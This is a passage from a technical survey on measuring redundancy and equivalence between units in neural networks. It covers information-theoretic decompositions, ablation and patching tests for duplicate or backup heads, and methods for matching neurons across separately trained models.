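3. But f(X) and g(Y) are always equal, and a variable can be independent of its own copy only if it is constant. Each value of Λ therefore leaves one possible value of Λ′, so Λ determines Λ′.

If both variables are natural latents, the argument works in both directions and they are recoding-equivalent.

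Many pairs of units have no exact natural latent. Two units have one only if they are independent given their common variable, which means that their common information equals their mutual information. The flipped copy does not meet this condition. *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2019) defines a similar split by recoding the units as (e1,u) and (e2,u), where each remainder e shares at most ε bits with the other unit. The paper states that u is unique up to invertible transformations, but this is false if ε is large. For example, if the units are identical fair bits and ε = 1, u can be either the bit or a constant.

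Wentworth and Lorell's result weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. Let ε_med be the mutual information left between the parts once Λ is known, and let each part leave at most ε_red bits of Λ′ unknown. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

If two approximate natural latents have errors of 0.01 bits on every condition, each leaves at most 0.03 bits of the other unknown, so their information distance is at most 0.06 bits.

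The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, and Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping small parts into larger ones. Suppose 22 neurons each copy b1 with independent 10% errors. No two of them have any common information. But if we divide them into two groups of 11, the majority value in each group equals b1 on all but 0.03% of inputs, so less than 0.004 bits of b1 remain unknown given either group. The groups are independent once b1 is known, so b1 is a good approximate natural latent.

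Their worked example shows how hard it can be to satisfy both conditions. Someone flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, without knowing its bias, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The majority result of the first batch is almost redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of it unknown. The theorem then implies that the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of the majority unknown, and the actual value is about 0.04. But the majority is a poor mediator, because the batches share about 3.9 bits and still share about 2.9 once the majority is known. The exact bias mediates perfectly, but no finite batch can determine it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine but leaves more of the shared information unexplained, so the researcher again has to choose a resolution.

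Wentworth and Lorell aim to guarantee translation between two models that make the same predictions about X and Y. If each model has a variable that satisfies mediation, and the first model's variable is also a natural latent, then the first variable is a function of the second. Only natural latents have this guarantee. The second model could use X itself or Y itself as its variable, so the first model's variable has to be a function of X alone and also of Y alone. The theorem ensures that a translation exists in Shannon's sense, but the translation could be a lookup table. The paper contains no tests on trained networks.

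### Shared information about a target

Researchers often care only about the information two units share about a target T, such as the correct label of an image. Mutual information between the units can't isolate this, because it also counts any shared details unrelated to the label.

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that X and Y have about T into four parts. Redundant information R is available from either unit alone, unique information U_X or U_Y is available from only one of them, and synergistic information S is available only from both together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two letters, which carry redundant information if they contain the same message and synergistic information if one contains an encrypted message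 and the other explains how to decrypt it.

The parts have to satisfy three equations:

I(X;T) = R + U_X

I(Y;T) = R + U_Y

I(X,Y;T) = R + U_X + U_Y + S.

With four unknowns, these equations fix only the difference

R − S = I(X;T) + I(Y;T) − I(X,Y;T).

To find the parts themselves, we need a separate definition of one of them, usually R.

*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) summarizes Williams and Beer's own definition of shared information. For each value of the target, the definition takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two units give about that value, then averages these minimums. In an example called the two-bit copy, the units are the independent bits b1 and b2, and the target is the pair (b1, b2). Each unit gives one bit of information about every value of the target, so the definition counts one bit as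 shared even though the units are independent.

1. Each of the target's four values has a probability of 1/4.
2. Learning b1 raises the probability of the actual value to 1/2, which is 1 bit of information. Learning b2 does the same.
3. The minimum is therefore 1 bit for every value, so R is 1 bit.
4. Each unit has 1 bit about the target, so both unique parts are 0. The total is 2 bits, so S is 1 bit.

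But b1 and b2 have nothing in common, so we would expect each to contribute 1 unique bit, with no redundancy or synergy. The definition mistakes equal amounts of information for the same information, as does comparing two units by their entropies. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) also reports this objection to the definition.

Not everyone agrees that the redundancy should be exactly 0. *On extractable shared information* (2017) cites an argument from game theory that independent variables can share some information about a target, but reports that 1 bit is generally considered too much.

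### The main repairs and what they give up

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. Harder and colleagues proposed a common fix, the identity axiom, which requires the redundancy of two units about their own pair, T = (X,Y), to equal I(X;Y). This gives 0 for the two-bit copy. However, their own measure works only for two units, and with three or more the axiom conflicts with the requirement that every part of the decomposition be non-negative. A small example with the units b1, b2 and e shows why, where e is 1 when b1 and b2 are equal and the target is all three units together.

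1. Any two units determine the third, so the target has 2 bits.
2. Any two units are independent, and the target is a recoding of that pair. The axiom therefore requires every pair to have zero redundancy.
3. Each unit has 1 bit about the target. The other two units also provide this bit together, though neither does alone.
4. This gives three separate parts of 1 bit each, for a total of 3 bits. Since there are only 2 bits to divide, some other part has to be negative.

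Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, show that the conflict remains even if the axiom applies only to independent units. They also prove that no decomposition can combine non-negative parts, invariance under invertible recodings, and a chain rule for the target. The chain rule makes redundancy about (T1,T2) equal to redundancy about T1 plus redundancy about T2 once T1 is known. It is a natural way to get 0 for the two-bit copy, because b2 provides no information about b1, and b1 provides nothing further once it is known.

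A measure that changes under recoding would assign different values to two versions of the same unit, so researchers who study equivalence should keep invariance and give up one of the other two properties.

Another repair defines the redundancy R as the information that the common variable carries about the target T. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes this variable as the largest one that every source determines. This definition gives 0 for the two-bit copy, but it is as fragile as common information itself. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) objects that R is 0 whenever every combination of source values can occur. If T is b1 and the units are b1 and a copy of it that is sometimes flipped, R is 0, although both units provide the copy's 0.53 bits about T. Since R − S must be 0.53, the synergy S is then −0.53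 bits.

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral's 2021 measure defines redundancy as the information about the target that we gain by learning that at least one unit has its actual value. In the two-bit copy, this rules out one of four outcomes and raises the probability of the correct one from 1/4 to 1/3, so the redundancy is 0.42 bits. If the target is e instead, the probability of its correct value falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the redundancy is −0.58 bits. Parts can therefore be negative under this measure. Liardi and colleagues note that supporters of such measures interpret negative parts as misinformation about the target.

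### How many neurons hold a piece of information

In *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) used this last measure to study how a layer distributes information about the correct label. Their score, representational complexity, is the average number of neurons needed to obtain a piece of that information. The score is 1 if single neurons provide all the information, and equals the number of neurons in the layer if only the whole layer provides it. Four neurons that each indicate one of four classes score 1, while four two-state neurons that encode 16 classes as binary numbers score 1.67.

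They trained small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and limited each activation to four or eight levels during both training and analysis. The eight-level networks classified 95.1% of test images correctly. In three successive layers of five neurons, complexity fell from layer to layer and during training, so more of the information about the digit could be obtained from fewer neurons.

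Ehrlich and colleagues could not analyze larger layers in full, because five neurons produce 7,579 parts and six produce over 7.8 million. Analyzing only five neurons from a larger layer can underestimate complexity, because it misses information spread over more neurons, or overestimate it, because an unselected neuron may provide the information alone. Their preferred method combines neurons into groups of d. If the groups have a complexity of C, the true complexity lies between C and dC. The upper bound is twice the lower bound for pairs of neurons, but 200 times the lower bound for a layer of 1,000 neurons in five groups.

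Complexity also doesn't measure how many neurons contain the same information. Two neurons that each contain the whole label have a complexity of 1, and so would two that each contain a different half of it, if we count their information as unique.

### Averages that need no definition of redundancy

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, avoid the dispute over R by measuring only averages that ordinary entropies determine. For units X₁ to Xₙ, the average degree of redundancy is

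r = Σ I(Xᵢ;T) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;T),

the average number of single units that provide a piece of information. The average degree of vulnerability is

v = Σ I(Xᵢ;T | all other units) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;T),

the average number of units that are indispensable for it. The number of entropies needed grows only in proportion to the number of units. Simple cases give:

| Units | Target | r | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 and a perfect copy | b1 | 2 | 0 |
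| b1 and b2 | (b1,b2) | 1 | 1 |
| b1 and b2 | e, whether they are equal | 0 | 2 |

These averages don't show which decomposition of the two-bit copy is right, because r = 1 both for two unique bits and for Williams and Beer's one redundant bit and one synergistic bit.

In quantized MNIST classifiers, Gutknecht and colleagues found that redundancy about the label rose sharply in the first pass through the training data and was higher in later layers. Vulnerability fell during training and from each layer to the next. The researchers suggest that later layers carry less information about the input and so have spare capacity to encode the label redundantly.

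They also studied networks that compress photographs of faces and reconstruct them. Among networks with 12 to 20 units in the middle layer, those with fewer units had less redundancy and more vulnerability. With 128 units in the middle layer, vulnerability was zero in every layer, up to numerical error.

The results for faces are weaker evidence of copying than those for digits. Gutknecht and colleagues treat the training images as the whole population, and for faces the target is the image itself. Suppose 128 independent units each carry 2 bits about 10,000 images. Those amounts add up to 256 bits, but the units together can't provide more than 13.3 bits, because that is enough to identify every image. The formulas then give a redundancy of about 19 and a vulnerability of 0, even though the units are independent. This is less of a problem for the digit classifiers because the label has only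 ten values and the layers compared have only five neurons each.

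## Telling duplicates from one signal passed on in a new code

If units A and B are at an information distance near zero, there are three possible explanations:

- **A passed-on signal.** The network computed B from A.
- **Separate computation.** The network computed A and B separately from the input. B is a duplicate of A if it can also stand in for A downstream.
- **Coincidence.** A and B represent different things that go together on the tested inputs.

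Removing unit A also removes the information from unit B if the network computed B from A, but not if it computed B separately. If A and B match only by coincidence, new inputs can break the match without any change to the network.

### Three networks with the same recordings

Suppose A outputs 1 on French text and 0 on everything else, while B does the opposite. Three networks could produce these outputs. In one, B computes 1 − A from A's output. In another, B detects French from the words themselves, without using A. In a third, B detects legal prose, and the French texts in the test corpus are again the same as the legal texts.

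The table of counts is the same for all three networks, so in each, D is 0 and maps trained to predict each unit from the other succeed. No statistic computed from the recorded values of A and B can distinguish the networks.

The Rajski distance is also symmetric, so it can't show which unit depends on the other. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, calls a symmetric information measure "blind to the direction of causation". It describes a remedy by Tononi and colleagues, who inject noise into one part of a system at a time and remeasure the mutual information. In the example, we could flip A on a random half of the runs. In the network where B is 1 − A, B flips too and the distance stays at 0. In the other two networks, B doesn't change and the distance rises from 0 to 1.

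If a network has internal noise, a researcher can instead run it repeatedly on the same input. With the input fixed, units A and B vary together only if one receives the other's noise or both receive noise from a shared source.

### Signals that stay in the residual stream

Passed-on signals are common in transformers because each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. If xₖ is the vector that enters layer k, then

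xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + output of layer k.

A signal that layer 3 writes is still in the vector at layer 10 unless a layer in between cancels it. So when units in different layers match, the natural first guess is that a signal was passed on. Two heads in the same layer can't pass signals to each other, because they read the same vector and add their outputs in parallel, but both may pass on a signal from the same earlier unit.

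In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) found a signal that changes code as it passes through a small transformer. The transformer classifies jets, narrow sprays of particles in a collider, by whether they came from a top quark or from lighter quarks and gluons. The network's final classifier scored 0.111 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when applied to the fourth layer's output, and 0.973 when applied to the next block's output. The signal was already present before that block, since a new linear classifier scored 0.977 when trained on the fourth layer's output and 0.971 when trained on the first layer's.

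The information about the jet's origin was therefore available from the first layer on, and the later block mainly translated it into a code the final classifier could use. Even the score of 0.111 was a sign that the information was present, because reversing the classifier's ranking would have given 0.889. These tests concern only the jet's origin, so they don't show that the layers are equivalent in other respects.

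### Varying the inputs to break coincidences

The easiest test is to add inputs that fit one unit's possible meaning but not the other's. For the neurons that might detect French or legal prose, these would be French novels and English contracts. If B still mirrors A on both, the match can't be explained by the overlap between French and legal prose in the original inputs.

Testing more inputs of the same kind helps much less. If A and B match on 10,000 passages drawn at random from a corpus, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most 0.03% of that corpus, but this bound doesn't apply to a corpus with different kinds of text.

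Pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect are especially useful. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* makes false versions of true statements by replacing one attribute with another of the same type. The subject, the relation and the rest of the wording stay the same, so none of them can explain a change in a unit's response.

When researchers can't produce new inputs, they can subtract the effect of a suspected common cause. In the jet data, a jet's mass alone explains 59% of the variance in D₂, a measure of two-part structure. Rai and Ganguly removed the part of D₂ that mass predicts, and a linear map from the network's activations still predicted the remainder with an R² of 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the original measure. The network therefore encoded information about D₂ beyond what mass predicts. This control works only for causes that researchers have thought of and measured.

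### Changing A and watching B

A researcher can test whether the network computes B from A by patching A, which means replacing its value partway through a run with the value it takes on another input, as in the interchange interventions described earlier. If B takes the value that normally goes with A's new value, B carries a signal passed on from A. If B stays the same, the network didn't need A to compute B on that input. If B changes to some other value, it depends on both A and other units.

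Rai and Ganguly replaced the output of one head at a time and measured how far the outputs of later heads moved. Replacing the output of L0H1, a head in the first layer, moved four later heads by 1.19 to 1.45 units, and replacing that of its neighbour L0H2 moved the same heads by 0.85 to 0.90. The size of these changes shows that the later heads depend on both, but not that they carry the same information. To test that, a researcher could take a map trained to predict a later head's output from an earlier head's, and check whether it still predicts the later output after the earlier one is replaced.

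An unchanged B can also be misleading. If a unit C holds another copy of A's information and B can use either copy, B changes only when the researcher patches A and C together.

### Removing A, B and both

Patching shows how the network computes B, but not whether B can replace A downstream. To test that, researchers ablate (remove) A alone, B alone, and both together, and compare the damage.

One careful way to do this uses an original input and a counterpart with a different correct answer. To remove a unit, run the network on the original input but give the unit its value from the counterpart. To restore a unit, run the network on the counterpart but give the unit its original value. The table shows idealized results, as the share of the original performance lost or recovered:

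| Relation between A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore A | Restore B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates that can replace each other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A chain from A to B to the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Units that are useful only together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent contributions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two copies, but later parts read only A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

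If two units are duplicates, the network fails only when it loses both. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that removing one of two redundant heads therefore makes it look unimportant. If one unit instead passes its signal to the other, removing either does all the damage, and removing the second adds none. Units that are useful only together show the same pattern of damage, but restoring just one of them repairs nothing.

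Removing both units does more damage than the sum of the damages from removing each alone if they are duplicates (1 against 0), less if they form a chain or are useful only together (1 against 2), and the same amount if they contribute independently. The damage from removing both can also be less than the sum because performance has reached a floor. If removing either unit already reduces accuracy to chance, removing both can't reduce it further.

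Transformers complicate this because they add the outputs of different heads. Suppose two heads write the same signal and a later part of the network uses the sum. Removing either head halves the signal, so the damage from removing the first head, the second, and both may be 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the same as for independent contributions. The damage is 0, 0 and 1 only if half the signal is enough, for example because a later neuron's input only needs to cross a threshold. The removal test therefore measures whether units can replace each other, not whether they carry the same information.

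Chains often have a bypass, where A also feeds a later part directly. If B copies A and the later part adds the two, removing A eliminates the whole sum, because B loses its signal too, while removing B only halves it.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes similar relations as logic gates: OR for parts that can replace each other, AND for parts that the network needs together, and ADDER for parts whose effects add up. It proves that searches based only on removal can find every part of an AND or ADDER gate but not every part of an OR gate.

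*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies the difference between removal and restoration, and defines a unit's interaction with the rest of the network as the damage from removing it minus the recovery from restoring it. In the idealized table, the interaction is −1 for duplicates, +1 for units that are useful only together, and 0 for the rest. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads for choosing the right name had negative interactions, which explains why removal scores miss them. Heads that detect repeated words had almost no effect when restored alone, because they matter only when other heads are active too.

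Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction shrinks as the two inputs produce more similar activations. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between removal and restoration scores was 0.92 when the counterpart input only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it differed more. Very similar inputs can therefore make duplicates look like independent contributions.

Tests on pairs can miss larger groups of duplicates, because if a network has three copies of a signal, removing any two does no damage. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied small transformers that reverse or sort sequences, and found that removing a group of early components together did 14 times the damage predicted from removing them separately.

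*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the name task. It measured each head's gain, which is how much the head improved predictions when added to a combination of the others. A head's redundancy is its gain on its own minus its smallest gain in any combination, and its synergy is its largest gain minus its gain on its own. If A and B are idealized duplicates, A gains 1 alone and 0 when B is present, so A's redundancy is 1. If they are useful only together, A gains 0 alone and 1 when B is present, so A's synergy is 1. The method distinguished redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs, which a single score per pair can't always do. But the number of combinations doubles with every added head, so an exhaustive test is practical only for small groups.

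### Which unit do later parts read?

Changing each of two matching units, A and B, while holding the other at its original value shows which one later parts of the network use. If only the change to A affects the answer, later parts don't need B's copy on those inputs. If only the change to B does, A affects the answer only through B.

In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for models that process both images and text. They call a head causally redundant if replacing its output with random noise of the same mean and covariance barely changes the layer's output. They call a head information redundant if its own output barely changes when noise replaces the image and the text. A head can be causally redundant even if its output depends strongly on the image and text.

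In both cases, "redundant" means negligible, not duplicated by another head. Two heads that write the same strong signal would usually not count as redundant under either test, because replacing one with noise changes the layer's output even if the final answer stays the same. The cut-offs are also strict. A head qualifies only if its score is more than three standard deviations below the mean. Scores can't be negative, so no head can qualify if the standard deviation is more than a third of the mean. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) similarly separates redundancy about a target from overlap among the channels of a layer.

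### Two "redundant" heads in a jet tagger

Rai and Ganguly conclude that L0H1 and L0H2, the two heads in the first layer, are strongly redundant. They removed a head by setting its output scaling factor to zero, then measured the drop in the network's average margin in favour of a top quark. Removing both heads together lowered the margin by 0.732, while the drops from removing each head alone add up to 2.244. They take this to mean that each head partly compensates for the other.

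According to the idealized table, this is the wrong sign for duplicates. If each head could replace the other, the joint damage would be greater than the sum of the separate damages. Joint damage below that sum would fit a chain, two heads that are useful only together, or a floor on performance. The design rules out a chain because the heads run in parallel in the same layer.

The damage from removing each head alone is also hard to explain. The study's table lists only the sum of these damages for each pair, but the pairs overlap, so the individual values can be calculated. They are about 1.51 for L0H1 and 0.73 for L0H2. Removing both heads therefore did the same damage as removing L0H2 alone, and less than half the damage of removing L0H1 alone. None of the idealized relations gives this result. If the figures are correct, L0H2 would have to push the output away from the right answer when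 L0H1 is missing, rather than compensate for its absence.

In all four pairs of heads that share a layer, removing both heads does the same damage, to within rounding, as removing only the less damaging one. This is true of none of the 11 pairs from different layers. One possible cause is a software error in which the second removal within a layer cancelled the first, leaving one head active. Repeating the test while checking that both scaling factors are zero would show whether this happened.

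The study's other evidence is mixed. The heads' mean outputs point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, but two outputs can have parallel means and still vary from jet to jet in unrelated ways. Adding L0H2 to a reduced network that already had L0H1 and two other heads raised its score only from 0.905 to 0.909, which suggests some overlap. But both heads are among the six whose individual removal does the most damage, and removing a head that another can replace should do little damage. The two heads also shifted the network's margin in opposite directions when their outputs were transplanted from intact jets into scrambled ones.

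*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) similarly concludes that features in Geneformer, a model trained on single-cell data, carry redundant copies of the same information. Removing two features from the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. But if each copy could replace the others, removing the last one should do the most damage, and the third removal typically added little.

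### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing heads from GPT-2 small gives a result much closer to the pattern for duplicates. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues traced how the model chooses the right name. They found backup heads that don't normally copy the name to the output but start doing so when the main heads are removed. This kind of compensation is generally called self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported something similar between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model, and called it the Hydra effect.

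*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the effect on the name task. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's margin for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each separately. In the jet tagger, this ratio was 0.33.

To test whether the rise in the backups' output causes the repair, the researchers removed the main heads and held the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. They also tested whether the rise came from normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream before later parts use it. Removing a head can change the scale and amplify whatever remains. When they kept the original scaling, the backups still showed about 80% of the growth in their importance, so normalization can't explain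 most of it.

The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit in the intact model. The two can have the same activations, the same effect when removed alone, and the same influence on the output under small changes. Units with the same activations are also at the same information distance from the main head, so no such distance measured on the intact model can identify the backup. The proposed method instead compares the effect of removing each head before and after the main heads are removed. Given a randomly chosen known backup head and a randomly chosen other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method that uses only the intact model. A score based on which heads are active together reached 93% without removing the main heads, but removing the heads it selected reproduced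 the effect of removing the known backups much less closely.

Self-repair can therefore hide real duplicates before a removal, and it can also make different units look like duplicates afterwards.

### Doses, counterweights and unnatural activations

Ablation can also push a unit to values it never takes in normal use. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts all such changes on one scale, λ. For a true statement and its false counterpart, λ is +1 when a unit keeps its original value, 0 at the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and −1 when it has the counterpart's value.

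Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on a true statement and 3 on the false version. Setting it to 0 in the run on the true statement corresponds to a λ of −7. This removes the signal for "true" and also sends a signal for "false" far stronger than any the network normally receives. Replacing the neuron's output with its average over the data set is milder, but it can still be extreme for pairs whose two values are close together.

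Unusual inputs cause similar problems. When Rai and Ganguly added random noise to the particles' momenta, the network predicted with high confidence that the jets did not come from top quarks, at every noise level they tried. They recommend replacing particles with those from other real jets instead. Removing more of a network can also do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the margin for the right name by 3.68, less than patching only the 26 heads known to take part in the task.

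A scale of doses also helps to distinguish a backup that switches on from a unit that was active all along. If B switches on only when A's signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* instead found approximately straight lines. For 68 of 81 units in four language models, B's contribution E to the right answer followed

E = c + γλ,

where c and γ are constants for each unit, apart from a separate c for true and false statements. If γ is negative, B is a counterweight that opposes A in the intact model. For example, with c = 0 and γ = −1, B contributes −1 when A is intact and 0 when A is at the midpoint. A researcher who removed A's signal would see B's contribution rise by 1 and might conclude that B had taken over, although B had only stopped opposing A.

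A counterweight B can even be at zero distance from A, if it computes its output entirely from A's and reverses the sign. B then holds no separate copy of the information, and patching A would reveal this because B's output would change too. Fifty-two of the 68 units were counterweights, but this proportion may not hold elsewhere, because the study selected units whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false" and measured them on a single true-or-false task.

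*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M, a small language model. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, backup heads contributed more, and the opposition from copy-suppression heads, which work against the word the model is about to predict, fell almost to zero. The researchers then kept the retrieval heads but removed their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads' opposition still weakened, as expected of counterweights that read the retrieval heads directly. The backup heads' contribution barely changed or fell slightly, so their response to full removal must depend on another route through the network.

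## Matching neurons and learned features across whole networks

The tests described so far compare two units that a researcher already suspects of matching. In a whole network, the researcher first has to find these candidate pairs. Ten thousand units form about 50 million pairs, and fitting a map in each direction for every pair would take more than three years at one second per map. Researchers therefore score all pairs with a fast measure and run the slower tests only on the pairs with the highest scores.

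### From 50 million pairs to a short list

A search over many units usually has five steps:

1. Record all units on the same inputs, and drop those that almost never vary.
2. Score every pair with a cheap measure.
3. Shuffle the inputs, score the pairs again, and set a threshold that almost no shuffled pair passes.
4. Turn the remaining scores into one-to-one matches or clusters.
5. Recheck the best pairs on fresh inputs with a stronger test, such as the information distance at a stated resolution, maps fitted in both directions, or ablation.

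Step 1 matters because units that rarely fire can match by chance. Suppose 1,000 unrelated units each fire on just one of 10,000 inputs. They form about 500,000 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on the same input, so about 50 pairs will have a correlation of exactly 1. If each unit fires on two inputs, about 200 pairs will share one input and have a correlation of 0.5. Requiring a minimum number of active inputs removes these false matches, but it also removes real features that are rare in the sample.

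Correlation is the fastest score to compute for step 2. If we rescale every unit's activations to have mean 0 and variance 1, a single matrix multiplication gives all the correlations, and a graphics processor can do this in seconds for 10,000 units and 10,000 inputs. A coarse estimate of mutual information takes about 16 times as much work. We sort each unit's activations into four bins and replace the unit with four columns of zeros and ones, one for each bin. Multiplying these columns gives the tables of counts for all pairs.

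The choice of score determines which recodings the search can find:

| Score | Recodings it detects | Recodings it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation | Increasing straight lines and gentle increasing curves | Decreasing recodings and most strongly non-linear ones |
| Highest absolute correlation | The same, and their mirror images | Most strongly non-linear recodings |
| Mutual information of binned units | Any recoding that maps bins onto bins | Part of any recoding that cuts across bins |
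| Cosine between two features' directions | Rescaling | Any recoding that changes the direction |

For example, a unit spread evenly over [0,1] has a correlation of 0.92 with its cube, but the four-valued unit and its relabelling have a correlation of 0. A neuron that outputs 1 on French and 0 elsewhere has a correlation of −1 with one that outputs 0 on French and 5 elsewhere. A search for the highest correlation would rank this pair last, even though both neurons encode the same information.

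### Thresholds from shuffled data

Among 50 million pairs, some pairs of unrelated units will score high by chance. If activations are roughly Gaussian, the largest absolute correlation among unrelated pairs is about 5.6/√N for N inputs, or 0.056 for 10,000 inputs. With the same number of inputs and four bins per unit, the estimated mutual information between independent units averages 0.0006 bits, but the largest value among 50 million pairs is about 0.004 bits. A threshold set at the average would accept more than 20 million unrelated pairs.

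These formulas are unreliable for units that are usually zero and occasionally very active. Shuffling is safer because it preserves each unit's distribution of values. The researcher copies the recordings, reorders the inputs in the copy, and scores every original unit against every unit in the copy. With text, reordering whole passages is better than reordering single words, because neighbouring words often produce similar activations and shuffling them individually makes chance matches look rarer than they are.

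Passing this threshold shows only that two units are not independent, and with enough data almost any weak relation passes. With 100 million independent inputs, the largest chance correlation among ten billion pairs would be below 0.001. Equivalence requires a much higher score, since even two Gaussian activations with a correlation of 0.8 share only 0.74 bits of information.

Choosing the best of many candidates inflates its score. With 1,000 inputs, the best of 10,000 unrelated candidates has a correlation of about 0.12 with a given unit, and this drops to around 0 on fresh inputs. Rechecking a match therefore requires inputs that were not used in the search.

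### One-to-one matching or clusters

The simplest way to match two networks is to pair each unit with its highest-scoring partner, but several units can then share the same partner. One-to-one matching instead gives each unit a different partner, chosen to maximize the total score. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment in time that grows with the cube of the number of units.

One-to-one matching can separate the two most similar units. Suppose A1 scores 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 scores 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The other assignment totals 1.6, so the algorithm matches A1 with B2 even though A1 is more similar to B1.

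Within one network, clustering is more suitable, because a signal can have three copies or none. Clustering also suits comparisons of many networks, as when Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett clustered 500 latent dimensions by NMI. If a unit can join a cluster by being close to any one member, a chain of five links, each with a Rajski distance of 0.1, can connect two units that are 0.5 apart. Requiring every pair in a cluster to be close prevents this.

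### Four image classifiers

An early study of this kind, *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting points. All four reached about 59% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The study treated each channel, which applies one filter at every position in an image, as a unit. For each layer, it correlated every channel of one network with every channel of another over the validation images.

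Many channels had a close counterpart in the first layer, but few did in later layers:

| Layer | Units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, in case correlation had missed non-linear relations. They used 60,000 activation samples, bins that each held 5% of a unit's values, and a separate bin for values near zero. With this many samples, the bias from estimating probabilities by counting is only about 0.005 bits. Seven of the eight best conv1 pairs were the same as with correlation, and they concluded that correlation is an adequate measure of similarity between neurons.

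The agreement only weakly supports that conclusion. Near-copies have both high correlation and high mutual information, so the two measures can give the same best pairs even if they rank the rest differently. The result is evidence against exact but strongly non-linear recodings being common in conv1, because such pairs should have appeared among the eight with the most mutual information. But such recodings are least likely in conv1, since each channel applies a linear filter to the pixels and then a rectifier. The paper shows mutual-information matches only for the first two layers. The comparison would be more informative in conv4, where correlation found no match for 92% of the units. A direct test would be to search every layer for pairs with high mutual information and low correlation.

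### Neurons shared by language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to language models. They ran five versions of GPT2-medium, which differed only in their random seeds, on 100 million tokens (words and word fragments). Each model has 98,304 neurons, so comparing every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four requires nearly 39 billion correlations.

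A threshold from shuffled data would have been far too low with this many tokens, so they used a stricter baseline. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which turns the neurons into random mixtures. To compute a neuron's excess correlation, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, subtracted its highest correlation with any random mixture from that model, and averaged the difference over the four models. If a layer's individual neurons had no special role, the mixtures should match about as well as the neurons do.

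Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues say the threshold of 0.5 has no principled basis, and a neuron that passes it may still be far from equivalent to its match. The search also used the highest correlation rather than the highest absolute correlation, so it would have missed decreasing recodings and most of the strongly non-linear ones. The low percentages therefore don't show that the remaining 95% or more of neurons encode information the other models lack. Those models may encode it differently or spread it over several neurons.

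The researchers were surprised by how many shared neurons seemed to have duplicates in the same model, including 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text. But very few of these neurons had nearly the same weights. One suggested explanation is that they respond alike to common inputs but also respond to different rare ones, in which case they are not recoding-equivalent. Another is that each computes the same feature with different errors, so averaging them improves accuracy. Collecting the inputs to which two such neurons respond differently would help distinguish these explanations.

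A neuron's best match was usually at a similar depth, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest comparing only adjacent layers in larger models. For two 24-layer networks, comparing each layer with its counterpart and that layer's neighbours would cut the number of layer pairs from 576 to 70.

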